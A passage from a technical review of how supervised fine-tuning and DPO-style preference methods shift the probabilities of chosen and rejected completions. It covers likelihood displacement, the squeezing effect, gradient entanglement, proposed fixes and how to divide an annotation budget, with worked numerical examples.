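| no (target) | 0.300 | −0.700 | 0.552 |
| a | 0.300 | +0.300 | 0.203 |
| mild | 0.400 | +0.400 | 0.245 |

SFT lowers the scores of the other tokens even though, as Hong and colleagues correctly note, all but one of the terms in the loss are zero. For the score of an unwanted token with probability p, the SFT loss has a gradient of exactly p, and so does the unlikelihood penalty, −log(1 − p). Adding that penalty for "a" at this position with a weight of one would only double the push that SFT already gives that score.

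However, the indirect penalty can be weak. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that divides its probability equally among M candidate tokens. Its result implies that a small SFT step raises the target's log-probability in proportion to (M − 1)/M and lowers each rival's in proportion to 1/M. The gain and loss are equal with two candidates, but with a hundred, the target gains 99 times as much as any one rival loses, so the step barely lowers the log-probability of a particular wrong token.

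A lower score doesn't guarantee a lower probability either. If the model had given "mild" a probability of 0.9 and the other two words 0.05 each, the same step would lower the score of "mild" so much that the probability of "a" would rise to 0.09, while that of the target, "no", would rise to 0.24. At its own position, the target always becomes more likely relative to every other word, because its score rises while theirs fall.

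### A sentence that becomes 29 times likelier

Now suppose that SFT on many normal reports, including this one, changes the word probabilities as follows. The figures are invented, and "pneumothorax" has the same probability after "no" as after "a":

| Word | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| There | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| is | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| no (chosen sentence only) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 |
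| a (rejected sentence only) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| pneumothorax | 0.05 | 0.3 | 6 |

Both sentences start with a probability of 0.00075. The chosen one rises 86-fold to 0.065. The rejected one rises 29-fold to 0.022, even though the only word that makes it wrong becomes less likely.

The opening words, "There is", account for a factor of 7.2. Both sentences begin with them, so any method that makes them more likely in one sentence also makes them more likely in the other. This would happen even if the model were a lookup table with a separate entry for every context.

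The word "pneumothorax" follows "There is no" in the chosen sentence but "There is a" in the rejected one, so training on the chosen sentence never teaches the model to predict it after "There is a". In the table model, its probability in that context would have stayed at 0.05, and the rejected sentence would have become 4.8 times more likely instead of 29 times. The remaining factor of six comes from shared parameters, because what the network learns about chest X-ray vocabulary in one context carries over to the other.

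The shared words add 3.77 nats to the log-probability of each sentence, while the deciding word adds 0.69 to the chosen sentence and subtracts 0.41 from the rejected one. The 3.77 nats measure how far the model has learned to write like a radiologist. Its preference for the right finding is the 1.10-nat difference at the deciding word. In a plot of the two log-probabilities during training, both lines would rise steeply while a small gap opened between them, and most of the rise would come from the model learning the domain.

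Many preference pairs diverge much earlier than this one, often within a few words. For those pairs, the shared opening explains little of the rise in the rejected completion's probability, so any large rise has to come from shared parameters.

### How one completion affects another

Ren and Sutherland give a formula for this carry-over. They ask how one update on a training completion changes the log-probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of some other, observed completion. For small updates:

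change in log-probabilities ≈ −learning rate × normalisation × similarity × prediction gap

The names of the three terms come from Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which compares them to the analysis of forces in physics. In this comparison, the prediction gap is the force, and the other two terms determine how it acts on the observed text.

The prediction gap is the gradient from the previous example, the predicted distribution minus the target. It depends only on the training completion. When the model gives "no" a probability of 0.3, the upward push on its score is 0.7, and when the probability reaches 0.9, the push falls to 0.1. An example the model has already learned therefore has little effect on anything else.

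Similarity measures how much a weight change that alters the scores in one context also alters them in another. (It is the product of the score gradients in the two contexts, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel.) If training changes only the network's last layer, similarity reduces to a single number, the inner product of the network's vectors for the two contexts. Suppose that "There is a" is half as similar to "There is no" as "There is no" is to itself, and that "pneumothorax" has a probability of 0.05 after both. A training step that raises this probability to 0.12 after "There is no" would then raise it to about 0.08 after "There is a".

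Normalisation converts changes in score into changes in log-probability by subtracting the average change across the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities. If every score rises by two, no probability changes. In the example dominated by "mild", "a" became more likely because its score fell by less than the average.

For whole completions, the formula adds up the effect of each token in the training text on each token in the observed text. Ren and Sutherland illustrate the idea with a small network trained to classify handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 also makes it more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike. Over many updates, training on 4s and 9s reinforces this confusion.

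The formula assumes that the relative similarity of different texts stays fairly stable during training. Computing the similarity of two completions exactly would take far too much computation for a language model, so Ren and Sutherland tracked a lower bound on it and found that it was fairly stable.

Yuan and colleagues work with whole completions instead of single tokens, which gives a simpler condition. They studied preference methods, but if we remove the penalty from their equations, what remains describes SFT:

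change in chosen ≈ learning rate × (length of chosen gradient)²

change in rejected ≈ learning rate × inner product of the two gradients

A completion's gradient is the direction in weight space that raises its log-probability fastest. A small fine-tuning step on the preferred completion also makes the rejected completion more likely whenever their gradients are less than 90 degrees apart.

SFT can also shrink the margin. If the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, then the chosen completion gains 1 unit and the rejected one gains 1.2. Yuan and colleagues show that a small DPO step on the same pair would always widen the margin. They also observed that the rejected gradient is often longer than the chosen one. This suggests a better version of the missing-penalty argument, which is that SFT pushes down the alternatives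 to each target token but does not guarantee that the chosen completion will gain more than the rejected one.

To see which words make the gradients of chosen and rejected completions similar, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. In one version, the two completions were the same nine-word sentence except for the word "positive" or "negative". The gradients for those two words pointed in opposing directions, while those for the identical words were much more closely aligned, with some cosines close to 1. Lengthening the identical ending made the completions' overall gradients more similar. This test used DPO, but the pneumothorax example gives reason to expect the same word-by-word pattern under SFT.

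The condition also holds in newer models. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the cosine of the angle between the two gradients was typically positive in models from Pythia-410M to Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They measured this during preference optimisation, so it is only indirect evidence about SFT.

Their equations also show how strong a penalty must be to stop the rejected completion from becoming more likely. Suppose the gradients have equal length and a cosine of 0.5. If the penalty on the rejected completion has half the weight given to the chosen one, the rejected completion's probability stays level, and the chosen one's still rises three quarters as fast as under SFT alone. With a weaker penalty, both probabilities rise. Chen and colleagues saw this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with contrastive preference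 optimisation (CPO), a relative of DPO that adds an SFT term to the loss.

### Which texts rise and which fall

Ren and Sutherland added the comparison texts that the OPT-350M pilot lacked. They fine-tuned Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and small Qwen1.5 models on the chosen replies to 5,000 prompts from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of these prompts, they prepared a range of other texts, and every 25 updates they measured the probability the model assigned to each text as a reply.

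| Text offered as a reply to the prompt | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| Chosen reply | Rises throughout |
| Rejected reply | Rises slightly, then falls |
| ChatGPT's rewordings of the chosen reply | Rise slightly, then fall |
| Chosen reply to a question outside the training set | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Unrelated English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Chosen reply to another training question | Keeps rising, but more slowly than the chosen reply |
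| Randomly ordered words | Falls throughout |

Unrelated sentences, such as "The purple cat danced under the starry night sky with joyful abandon" in reply to a question about cigarette smells, also became more likely at first, just as the rejected replies did. It is implausible that SFT was teaching the model to prefer such sentences as answers. The early rise of a rejected reply mostly reflects that it is written in English, so it is poor evidence that the model is learning to give bad answers.

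The trends were similar across five models and both datasets, and their timing also fits the theory. The unrelated sentences started becoming less likely earlier than the replies to questions outside the training set did. Those replies read more like the dialogue the model was learning to write.

Ren and Sutherland explain the later fall in probability by two opposing effects. Training on the chosen reply also makes similar texts more likely, but this effect weakens as the gap between the model's predictions and the chosen reply closes. Because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one, making the chosen reply more likely also makes the others less likely, and this second effect eventually dominates. Shuffled words have so little in common with the chosen reply that they gain almost nothing from the first effect, so their probability falls from the start.

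The second half of this explanation can be literally true only of individual tokens, not of whole replies. In one set of runs, the average log-probability of the chosen replies rose from about −130 to −90. A reply with a log-probability of −90 still has a probability of only about 1 in 10^39, so its rise takes almost no probability from other replies. But as the model assigns more probability to the next word in the chosen reply, it leaves less for other words in that context, and through the shared weights this also affects similar contexts.

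The later fall does not show that the model has learned what people like. When Ren and Sutherland trained on the rejected replies instead, rewordings of those replies now held up better than rewordings of the chosen ones. SFT favours whatever it trains on and, to a lesser extent, whatever resembles it. Ren and Sutherland's test prompts also came from the training set, which the models saw several times, so part of the growing margin was memorisation. The curves looked different on unseen prompts, most of all for the chosen replies.

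This may also explain why rejected completions kept becoming more likely in the pilot but not here. A developer who makes only one or two passes through a large dataset may stop before their probability starts to fall. SFT can therefore appear to make rejected completions more or less likely, depending on when in training one measures their probability.

Texts can be similar in ways a reader might not expect. Those written by ChatGPT affected each other strongly regardless of topic, perhaps because they share turns of phrase. Ren and Sutherland also had ChatGPT reword each reply in two ways, first changing the form but not the meaning, then changing the meaning but not the form. During SFT, the versions that kept the form usually had the higher probability. They take this as a sign that SFT may be influenced more by form than by meaning. If so, examples alone may not be enough to teach a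 model to separate "There is a pneumothorax" from "There is no pneumothorax", which have almost the same form but opposite meanings.

### Programming and mathematics

In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) repeated the probing experiment on programming tasks, using code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 2,500 training examples. They report that SFT made the preferred programs more likely and all the others less likely, and they don't mention an early rise in the likelihood of rejected programs. They may have missed a short rise because they measured every 100 updates instead of every 25. Or there may have been no rise because their models had already learned to write code and had less of the domain left to learn.

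Yin and colleagues also prove that if the SFT loss reaches zero, the preferred program has a probability of one and the rejected program has a probability of zero. They use this to argue that SFT is enough for correctness, where tests can verify that an answer is as good as possible, but not for efficiency, where a faster program may always exist. The proof is sound, but few developers will ever reach zero loss, because every prompt would need a single target that the model reproduces word for word. If a prompt has two equally good targets in the data, the average loss for that prompt cannot fall below 0.69. The proof also doesn't cover training before the loss reaches zero, which is when the rejected completions become more likely.

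Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report the clearest case of chosen and rejected completions both becoming more likely in a large model, in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems in GSM8K from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not. When they ran SFT on the correct solutions alone, the log-probability of the wrong ones rose almost as much as that of the correct ones.

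The model itself generated both the correct and the wrong solutions, and the training data contained no wrong answers. As with SFT on winners, a model that fit the selected data perfectly would reproduce it, so wrong solutions to the training problems would have a probability of zero. Their probability rose instead, which shows that real training can be far from a perfect fit.

The sampling temperature may have contributed. Pang and colleagues sampled the solutions at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens appear more often than the model's own probabilities imply. A model trained on such text learns to favour its most likely tokens more strongly. That would raise the log-probability of all solutions sampled at this temperature, including the wrong ones.

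On the test problems, however, the model improved:

| Training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| SFT on the dataset's own solutions | 63.5 |
| SFT on the model's correct solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO on pairs | 61.8 |
| DPO on pairs plus an SFT term | 73.1 |

The recorded wrong solutions became more likely even as the share of wrong answers fell from 44 to 35 per cent. SFT on the dataset's own solutions improved accuracy by eight points but hardly raised the log-probabilities of the model's correct solutions. In both cases, changes in log-probability were a poor guide to changes in accuracy.

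Pang and colleagues suggest that SFT does worse than their best method because it lets wrong solutions become more likely. Their best method made correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. But ordinary DPO, which contains the same penalty on wrong solutions, did worse than SFT, so the penalty helped only in combination with the SFT term. The results support adding the penalty to imitation, but they do not show that the increased likelihood of wrong solutions is why SFT did worse.

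### When the rise does harm

Ren and Sutherland tested more directly whether making rejected replies more likely makes a model worse. As preparation for DPO, they trained one model on both the chosen and the rejected replies, which made the rejected ones considerably more likely. They then compared its answers with those of a model trained only on the chosen replies. ChatGPT and Claude each preferred the first model's answers 47 per cent of the time, about three points below an even split. In these datasets the rejected reply is often a reasonable one that happened to lose, and making reasonable replies more likely does little damage.

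In the invented example, the model wrote the false sentence "There is a pneumothorax" about a healthy patient once in 1,333 attempts before SFT and once in 46 afterwards. But among its statements in either of the two wordings, the share that were false fell from a half to a quarter. If the model's only job is to write reports, this share is the relevant measure, because a model that seldom produces a report sentence is of no use. For a general assistant that used to decline to interpret X-rays, the frequency of the false sentence matters more, since SFT would have given it a new way to mislead people. Frequency also matters for unsafe answers, where Yuan and colleagues point out that a wider margin between safe and unsafe answers is not reassuring if the unsafe answer has become more common.

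The harm is plainer when the deciding word becomes more likely. Suppose that one patient in ten in the training data has a pneumothorax, that every report is correct, and that the model can't yet tell the X-rays apart. The reports of sick patients raise the probability of "a" after "There is", and the reports of healthy ones lower it, until the model settles on 0.1 for everyone. If it started at 0.05, SFT on these correct reports has doubled the rate of false alarms among healthy patients. In terms of the decomposition, the contexts are too similar, so raising the probability of "a" for sick patients also raises it for healthy ones.

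A similar effect may explain why, in Ren and Sutherland's experiment, replies the model learned for some training questions also kept becoming more likely as answers to other questions. They see this as a possible cause of hallucinations in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. Unlike Schulman's explanation, this one does not depend on whether the model already knew the facts. However, Ren and Sutherland measured only log-probabilities, not how often the models gave such answers.

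*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes an experiment in which the effect did change the model's output. After learning a single text whose key word was "vermilion", the model began to use that word for the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand. These answers replaced ones it had previously given with high certainty. Of the measurements taken before training, the key word's probability best predicted how far the word would spread, so a developer could check for this risk in advance.

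## When the penalty also lowers the chosen completion

Hong and colleagues wanted a penalty on rejected completions because SFT can make them more likely. A negative gradient usually lowers their probability, but it often lowers the probability of the chosen completions too. DPO's loss allows this because it depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected completions. This doesn't explain why it happens so often or where the lost probability goes.

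### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland trace part of the problem to the way a model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three possible completions. The model gives 90 per cent to a favourite that appears in no preference pair, 9 per cent to the chosen completion and 1 per cent to the rejected one. We then apply a negative gradient to the rejected completion, with a step of size one on the scores. This is the SFT update with its sign reversed, so the rejected completion's score falls by 0.99 and every other score rises by that completion's own probability:

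| Completion | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 90% | +0.90 | 95.6% |
| Chosen | 9% | +0.09 | 4.3% |
| Rejected | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

The step lowered the rejected completion's probability by less than one percentage point and the chosen completion's by almost five, which halved it. The chosen completion's score rose, but the most likely completion's score rose ten times as much, and probabilities depend only on relative scores.

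Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It gets worse as the model puts more probability on its most likely completion and less on the rejected one. If the rejected completion were the most likely at 90 per cent, with the chosen one at 9 per cent and a third at 1 per cent, the same step would raise the chosen one to 10.7 per cent. This is another reason to sample on-policy, because a completion the model has just produced is unlikely to be one of its least probable.

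DPO also pushes the chosen completion up directly. In the table's example, the two halves of a DPO update add up to +1 for the chosen completion, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for the favourite, and the chosen completion's probability rises to 21 per cent. Squeezing therefore can't explain a fall in that probability when the two completions are alternatives at the same position. But most real replies diverge within a few words. After that, the rejected reply's tokens follow text that the chosen reply does not contain, so no upward push offsets the negative gradient there, and its effects spread to other contexts through the shared weights.

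### Where the probability goes during DPO

Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after SFT and tracked the same kinds of text as before. Nearly all became less likely, including the chosen replies. The exception was the "greedy" reply, built by taking the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen reply. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, a larger increase than the chosen replies had during SFT.

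The models learned something about the preference. The margin grew, and rewordings of the chosen replies fell more slowly than rewordings of the rejected ones, though none of these rewordings appeared in training. But the lost probability went to text that the models were already likely to produce and that no annotator had judged. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after preference training.

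Their remedy looks perverse from the missing-penalty point of view. They prepare the model for DPO with the SFT on both chosen and rejected replies mentioned earlier. The rejected replies then start DPO with a higher probability, where a negative gradient does less squeezing. Two AI judges compared the resulting model with one that had gone through SFT on the chosen replies only, followed by the same DPO:

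| Epochs of DPO | Wins by ChatGPT's verdict (%) | Wins by Claude's verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 47 |
| 2 | 65 | 52 |
| 4 | 69 | 60 |
| 6 | 67 | 54 |

The judges agree on the direction of the gain but not on its size. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) retested the remedy in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, using the small model Pythia-410M and HH-RLHF data. It did not protect the chosen replies, whose log-probability fell by 12.2 nats with the remedy and 11.9 without it. But it reduced the fall for unrelated replies from 27.6 nats to 20.3. The remedy may therefore help mainly by preserving other reasonable replies, which matter more to users than the exact text in the dataset.

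### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the chosen completions' average log-probability while the preference loss improves. Whether it does harm depends on which completions gain. To find out, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. The table gives the chosen word's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts:

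| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" in other forms |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure" in other forms, "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no" in other forms, "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" in another form, "Yes" |

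The fall in the first row is the largest but is harmless, because a lower-case "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the last row, training a model to prefer one way of disagreeing over another made it more likely to agree.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. A language model scores each word by multiplying its internal state, called the hidden embedding, with a vector that belongs to the word. Suppose that both are single numbers and that the words' numbers are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". To widen the margin of "No" over "Never", training has to increase the state, because −1 is greater than −2. An increase of one adds 1 to the score of "Yes" and subtracts 1 from "No" and 2 from "Never":

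| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 85% | 53% |
| "Never" (rejected) | 5% | 1% |
| "Yes" | 10% | 46% |

The same principle applies to real embeddings, which have far more dimensions. The state moves along the difference between the two words' vectors. What the words share, here their negative meaning, cancels out of that difference, so the update does nothing to preserve it.

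Yuan and colleagues seem to contradict this by proving that DPO raises the probability of the chosen completion when both completions are single tokens. However, their proof keeps the hidden embedding fixed and trains only the last layer, whereas Razin and colleagues let both change, as in ordinary training.

### A refusal experiment and a similarity score

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model and labelled a refusal as better than a non-refusal. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, they used a reward model to choose the better one. The models already refused most requests, so more than 70 per cent of the pairs contained two refusals.

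After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. The developer's only goal was to increase refusals, so the drop was not a trade of safety for helpfulness. Using pairs generated by the models themselves did not prevent the drop, but the researchers sampled those pairs only once, before training.

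To find the pairs responsible, they derived a score called centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). One adds up the hidden embeddings at all positions of the chosen completion, and does the same for the rejected one:

CHES = inner product of the two sums − (length of the chosen sum)²

A high score means the model represents the two completions similarly. The researchers sorted UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen completions fell, while in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one completion into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict these drops.

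DPO raised the refusal rate when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. Training on all the pairs with an SFT term added to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less.

Filtering leaves little data to train on if it discards at least 85 per cent of the pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls likelihood displacement a critical issue but argues that such pairs may contain useful information even if a margin loss cannot use them directly. Displacement is also not always worth fixing. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, so in that setting the lost probability likely goes to answers about as good as the chosen ones.

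### Gradient entanglement

Yuan and colleagues explain the joint movement with the same gradients that describe SFT. For one small DPO step, up to a common positive factor:

change in chosen ≈ (length of chosen gradient)² − inner product

change in rejected ≈ inner product − (length of rejected gradient)²

Each completion's change depends on the other's gradient through the inner product, and they call this dependence gradient entanglement. If the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.6, the result depends on their lengths:

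| Length of chosen gradient | Length of rejected gradient | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| 2 | 1 | +2.8 | +0.2 |

The margin grows in every row, but only the first row shows the effect that the penalty's advocates want. In the third row, the loss makes the rejected completion more likely, even though it was designed to discourage it. This happens whenever the inner product exceeds the squared length of the rejected gradient, which requires the chosen gradient to be longer and the angle between the two to be small. The second row is probably more common, since the rejected gradient is often longer. CHES has the same form as the second row's condition, but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients.

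Both failures occur in practice. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on pairs of summaries, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected completions rose together on Mistral 7B, especially late in training, and fell together on Llama-3 8B. They consider a drop in the chosen completion's probability most worrying when that completion is close to ideal, such as a stronger model's answer or a human solution to a mathematics problem. If both completions came from a model still in training, it is less clear that the chosen one should become more likely.

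The entanglement is worse when the two completions share words. In their tests with GPT-2 on the sentiment of tweets, the chosen completion became more likely only if it was a single word. When both completions ended with the same words, as in "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", the chosen one became less likely, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer.

Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after the correct label and 0.6 after the wrong one. DPO pushes the word's score up by 0.1 in the first context and down by 0.4 in the second. The contexts are so similar that each push affects both, so the score falls even after the correct label. This doesn't harm the choice of label, because the correct label's score still rises relative to the wrong one's.

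The formulas are approximations that hold only for small steps. In the GPT-2 runs with shared endings, the chosen completion's probability should have risen according to the measured gradients, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the approximation was too loose.

### Why the reference model does not prevent the fall

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows why DPO's implicit KL penalty need not keep the chosen completion near its reference probability. Let t be a completion's new probability divided by its reference probability. The completion then contributes t × log t to the KL divergence, weighted by its reference probability. This contribution is zero when t is 1, negative when t is between 0 and 1, and lowest when t is about 0.37. The total over all completions cannot be negative, because when some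 completions lose probability, others must gain it.

However, DPO trains only on the completions in the dataset. Pipano and colleagues prove that a KL penalty covering only those completions would lead to the same loss. Under that narrower penalty, the best model cuts the probability of every completion in the dataset to at most 37 per cent of its reference value, as long as some completion outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. Such a completion almost certainly exists when the dataset has only two completions per prompt.

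Their method, SquaredPO, replaces t × log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest when t is 1. They tested it by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's 52 per cent of the time after one epoch but only 35 per cent after four. SquaredPO stayed at about 51 per cent throughout. Chosen completions still became less likely under SquaredPO, but the fall was smaller and less persistent. Of the chosen completions that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6 per cent kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2 per cent under SquaredPO. A 51 per cent win rate is barely an improvement on the starting model, so SquaredPO's advantage here was that it did no damage when training went on too long.

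### Limiting the penalty

Other fixes weaken the negative gradient once the rejected completion is already unlikely. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) note that a model can keep reducing the DPO loss just by making the rejected completion less likely. Their bounded DPO (BDPO) replaces the rejected completion's probability in the loss with a mixture, usually half the current probability plus half the reference probability. The mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, so driving the rejected completion's probability to zero widens the margin in the loss by at most 0.69 nats. Any further reduction in the loss has to come from making the chosen completion more likely. They also prove that, for a single pair, the chosen completion keeps at least half its reference probability if the loss falls at every step.

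On IFEval, the instruction-following test, BDPO scored 74.3 and DPO scored 72.7 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, they scored 27.2 and 25.3. These differences are small for a test with 541 prompts, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected completion's change in log-probability by a gate between zero and one. In one version, the gate depends on the geometric mean of that completion's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 when this mean is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and 0.08 when it is 0.05. The penalty therefore stays near full strength for plausible completions and fades for those the model would hardly ever produce. On Pythia-410M with HH-RLHF data, the chosen replies' log-probability rose by 1.2 nats instead of falling by 11.9, while the margin grew by 8.5 nats instead of 14.5.

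Displacement varied a lot in the same experiments. Ordinary DPO hardly changed the chosen replies' log-probability on LLaMA-7B with HH-RLHF, and raised it slightly with UltraFeedback. There is also still little evidence that the gate improves the answers users see. AI judges preferred the gated models in 52 to 69 per cent of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts, so each percentage has a standard error of about nine points.

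*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) penalises the favourite itself, using the reference model's greedy answer to each prompt as the favourite. The penalty applies only while the model still gives the rejected completion a higher probability than the chosen one. This raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 score of Llama-3-8B from 41.8 with DPO to 46.4, and that of Gemma-2-9B from 66.9 to 78.2. Sun does not report log-probabilities, so it is unclear whether less squeezing explains the gains. The greedy answer may also be good, in which case the penalty discourages an answer the developer wants.

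### Adding the SFT loss back

The oldest repair is to add an SFT term for the chosen completion, as Pang and colleagues did for mathematics. In terms of gradient entanglement, the term gives the chosen gradient more weight than the rejected one. Take the pair from the second row of the earlier table, with gradients of length 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6:

| Weight on chosen | Weight on rejected | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
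|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (SFT) | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| 1 | 1 (DPO) | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.8 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 1 | +2.8 | +0.8 |

Neither SFT nor DPO alone makes the chosen completion more likely and the rejected one less likely. Giving the chosen completion twice as much weight as the rejected one does both, but with four times as much, the rejected one becomes more likely again. For this pair, the ratio has to lie between 1.2 and 3.3. Every pair whose gradients do not point in exactly the same direction has a suitable range, but the range varies by pair. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest dividing each gradient by its length, which always gives a ratio within the range.

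A fixed SFT weight is cruder. Cho and colleagues calculate that with common settings (β at 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1), the SFT term's gradient on the chosen completion is at least ten times as large as DPO's. The imbalance grows during training because DPO's weight shrinks as the margin widens. When they trained a small model this way for 100 epochs on 1 per cent of UltraFeedback, the probabilities of the chosen completions moved towards one and those of the rejected completions towards zero, far from the reference model. SFT has the same effect when it memorises its targets, though few developers would train for so long on so little data.

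Cho and colleagues also examine DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when the chosen completion's probability falls below its reference value. In a toy problem, the penalty stopped the probability from falling but barely raised it above that value.

*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) combines an SFT term, or "anchor", with two limits on the penalty. The first stops widening the margin once it reaches a target. The second penalises the model for making individual tokens of the rejected completion too unlikely, since these tokens are often good English. The method scored higher than DPO in five of six comparisons across three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and two benchmarks.

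In Afanasyev and Iov's tests on Gemma3-4B, the full method scored 6.15 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.15 for DPO. It scored 5.74 without the limit on rejected tokens and 5.21 without the anchor, which is ordinary next-token prediction on the chosen completions. This suggests that the anchor matters most, since removing it eliminated most of the advantage over DPO on this benchmark. They did not test DPO with only an SFT term added, which would have shown whether the other parts are worth their extra settings.

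SFT and the penalty thus compensate for each other's weaknesses. SFT alone can raise the probability of the rejected completion as much as that of the chosen one, while the penalty can lower both. This fits Pang and colleagues' results on school mathematics, where the combination beat either method alone. It also fits the ORPO runs on Mistral, where only the middle of the three penalty weights raised the chosen completion's probability and lowered the rejected one's.

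## Comparisons of the methods on the same data or budget

Even if SFT and preference optimisation work best together, a developer still has to decide how much to spend on each. Experiments can guide this decision only if they hold something equal, such as the prompts, annotation cost, computation or starting model. Holding all four equal is hard because a preference pair contains two completions and a demonstration only one, and DPO usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT.

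Dubois and colleagues made an early comparison in 2023 with AlpacaFarm, the benchmark with simulated human raters. They started each method from the same SFT version of LLaMA 7B and used the same preference data. Further SFT on the preferred completions alone did little or nothing, while PPO clearly improved the model. This matches the result on Reddit summaries in the DPO paper. Both results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were weak and the preferred completions came from models much like the ones being trained.

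### Dividing an annotation budget

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied how to divide a fixed annotation budget between demonstrations and preference pairs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and smaller models from both families to summarise Reddit posts, give helpful answers, follow explicit instructions and solve school maths problems. The budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. Each budget went entirely to demonstrations, entirely to pairs, or to one of three mixtures, for which they ran SFT on the demonstrations and then DPO on the pairs.

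In the main experiments, a demonstration and a preference pair each counted as one example. SFT alone did best below about 1,000 examples. Above that, mixtures of the two did better, usually by more when they had a larger share of pairs. On every task except instruction-following, 5,000 examples with one quarter demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations. Using KTO instead of DPO gave a similar pattern.

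They then measured the budget in dollars instead of examples. With GPT-4o, a demonstration for the mathematics task cost them $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. At roughly these prices, $10 buys 5,000 demonstrations, or 1,250 demonstrations and 7,500 comparisons. For human labour, they cite $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, so the two cost about the same. Under most of the price ratios they simulated, spending most of the money on comparisons after some initial SFT worked better. The exceptions were small budgets and demonstrations that cost much less than comparisons.

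These prices leave out some costs. GPT-4o scored mathematics solutions from a Llama model that had already been trained on 1,000 demonstrations, and the price of a comparison does not seem to include the cost of those demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues also omit the cost of computation because it is small. By their figures, an hour of GPU rental costs $1.75 and covers 10,000 examples, or about $0.0002 each, not the $0.00001 given in their appendix. This is negligible next to the cost of human labour but about a sixth of the price of a GPT-4o comparison.

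Training on preference pairs without any demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. With 10,000 preference pairs and no SFT, Llama 3.1 8B improved only modestly. Moving a tenth of the budget or less to SFT raised performance by 15 to 20 per cent. The pretrained model often answered with just a number, and because DPO used it as the reference model, this held back the shift to step-by-step solutions. Lowering DPO's β helped slightly.

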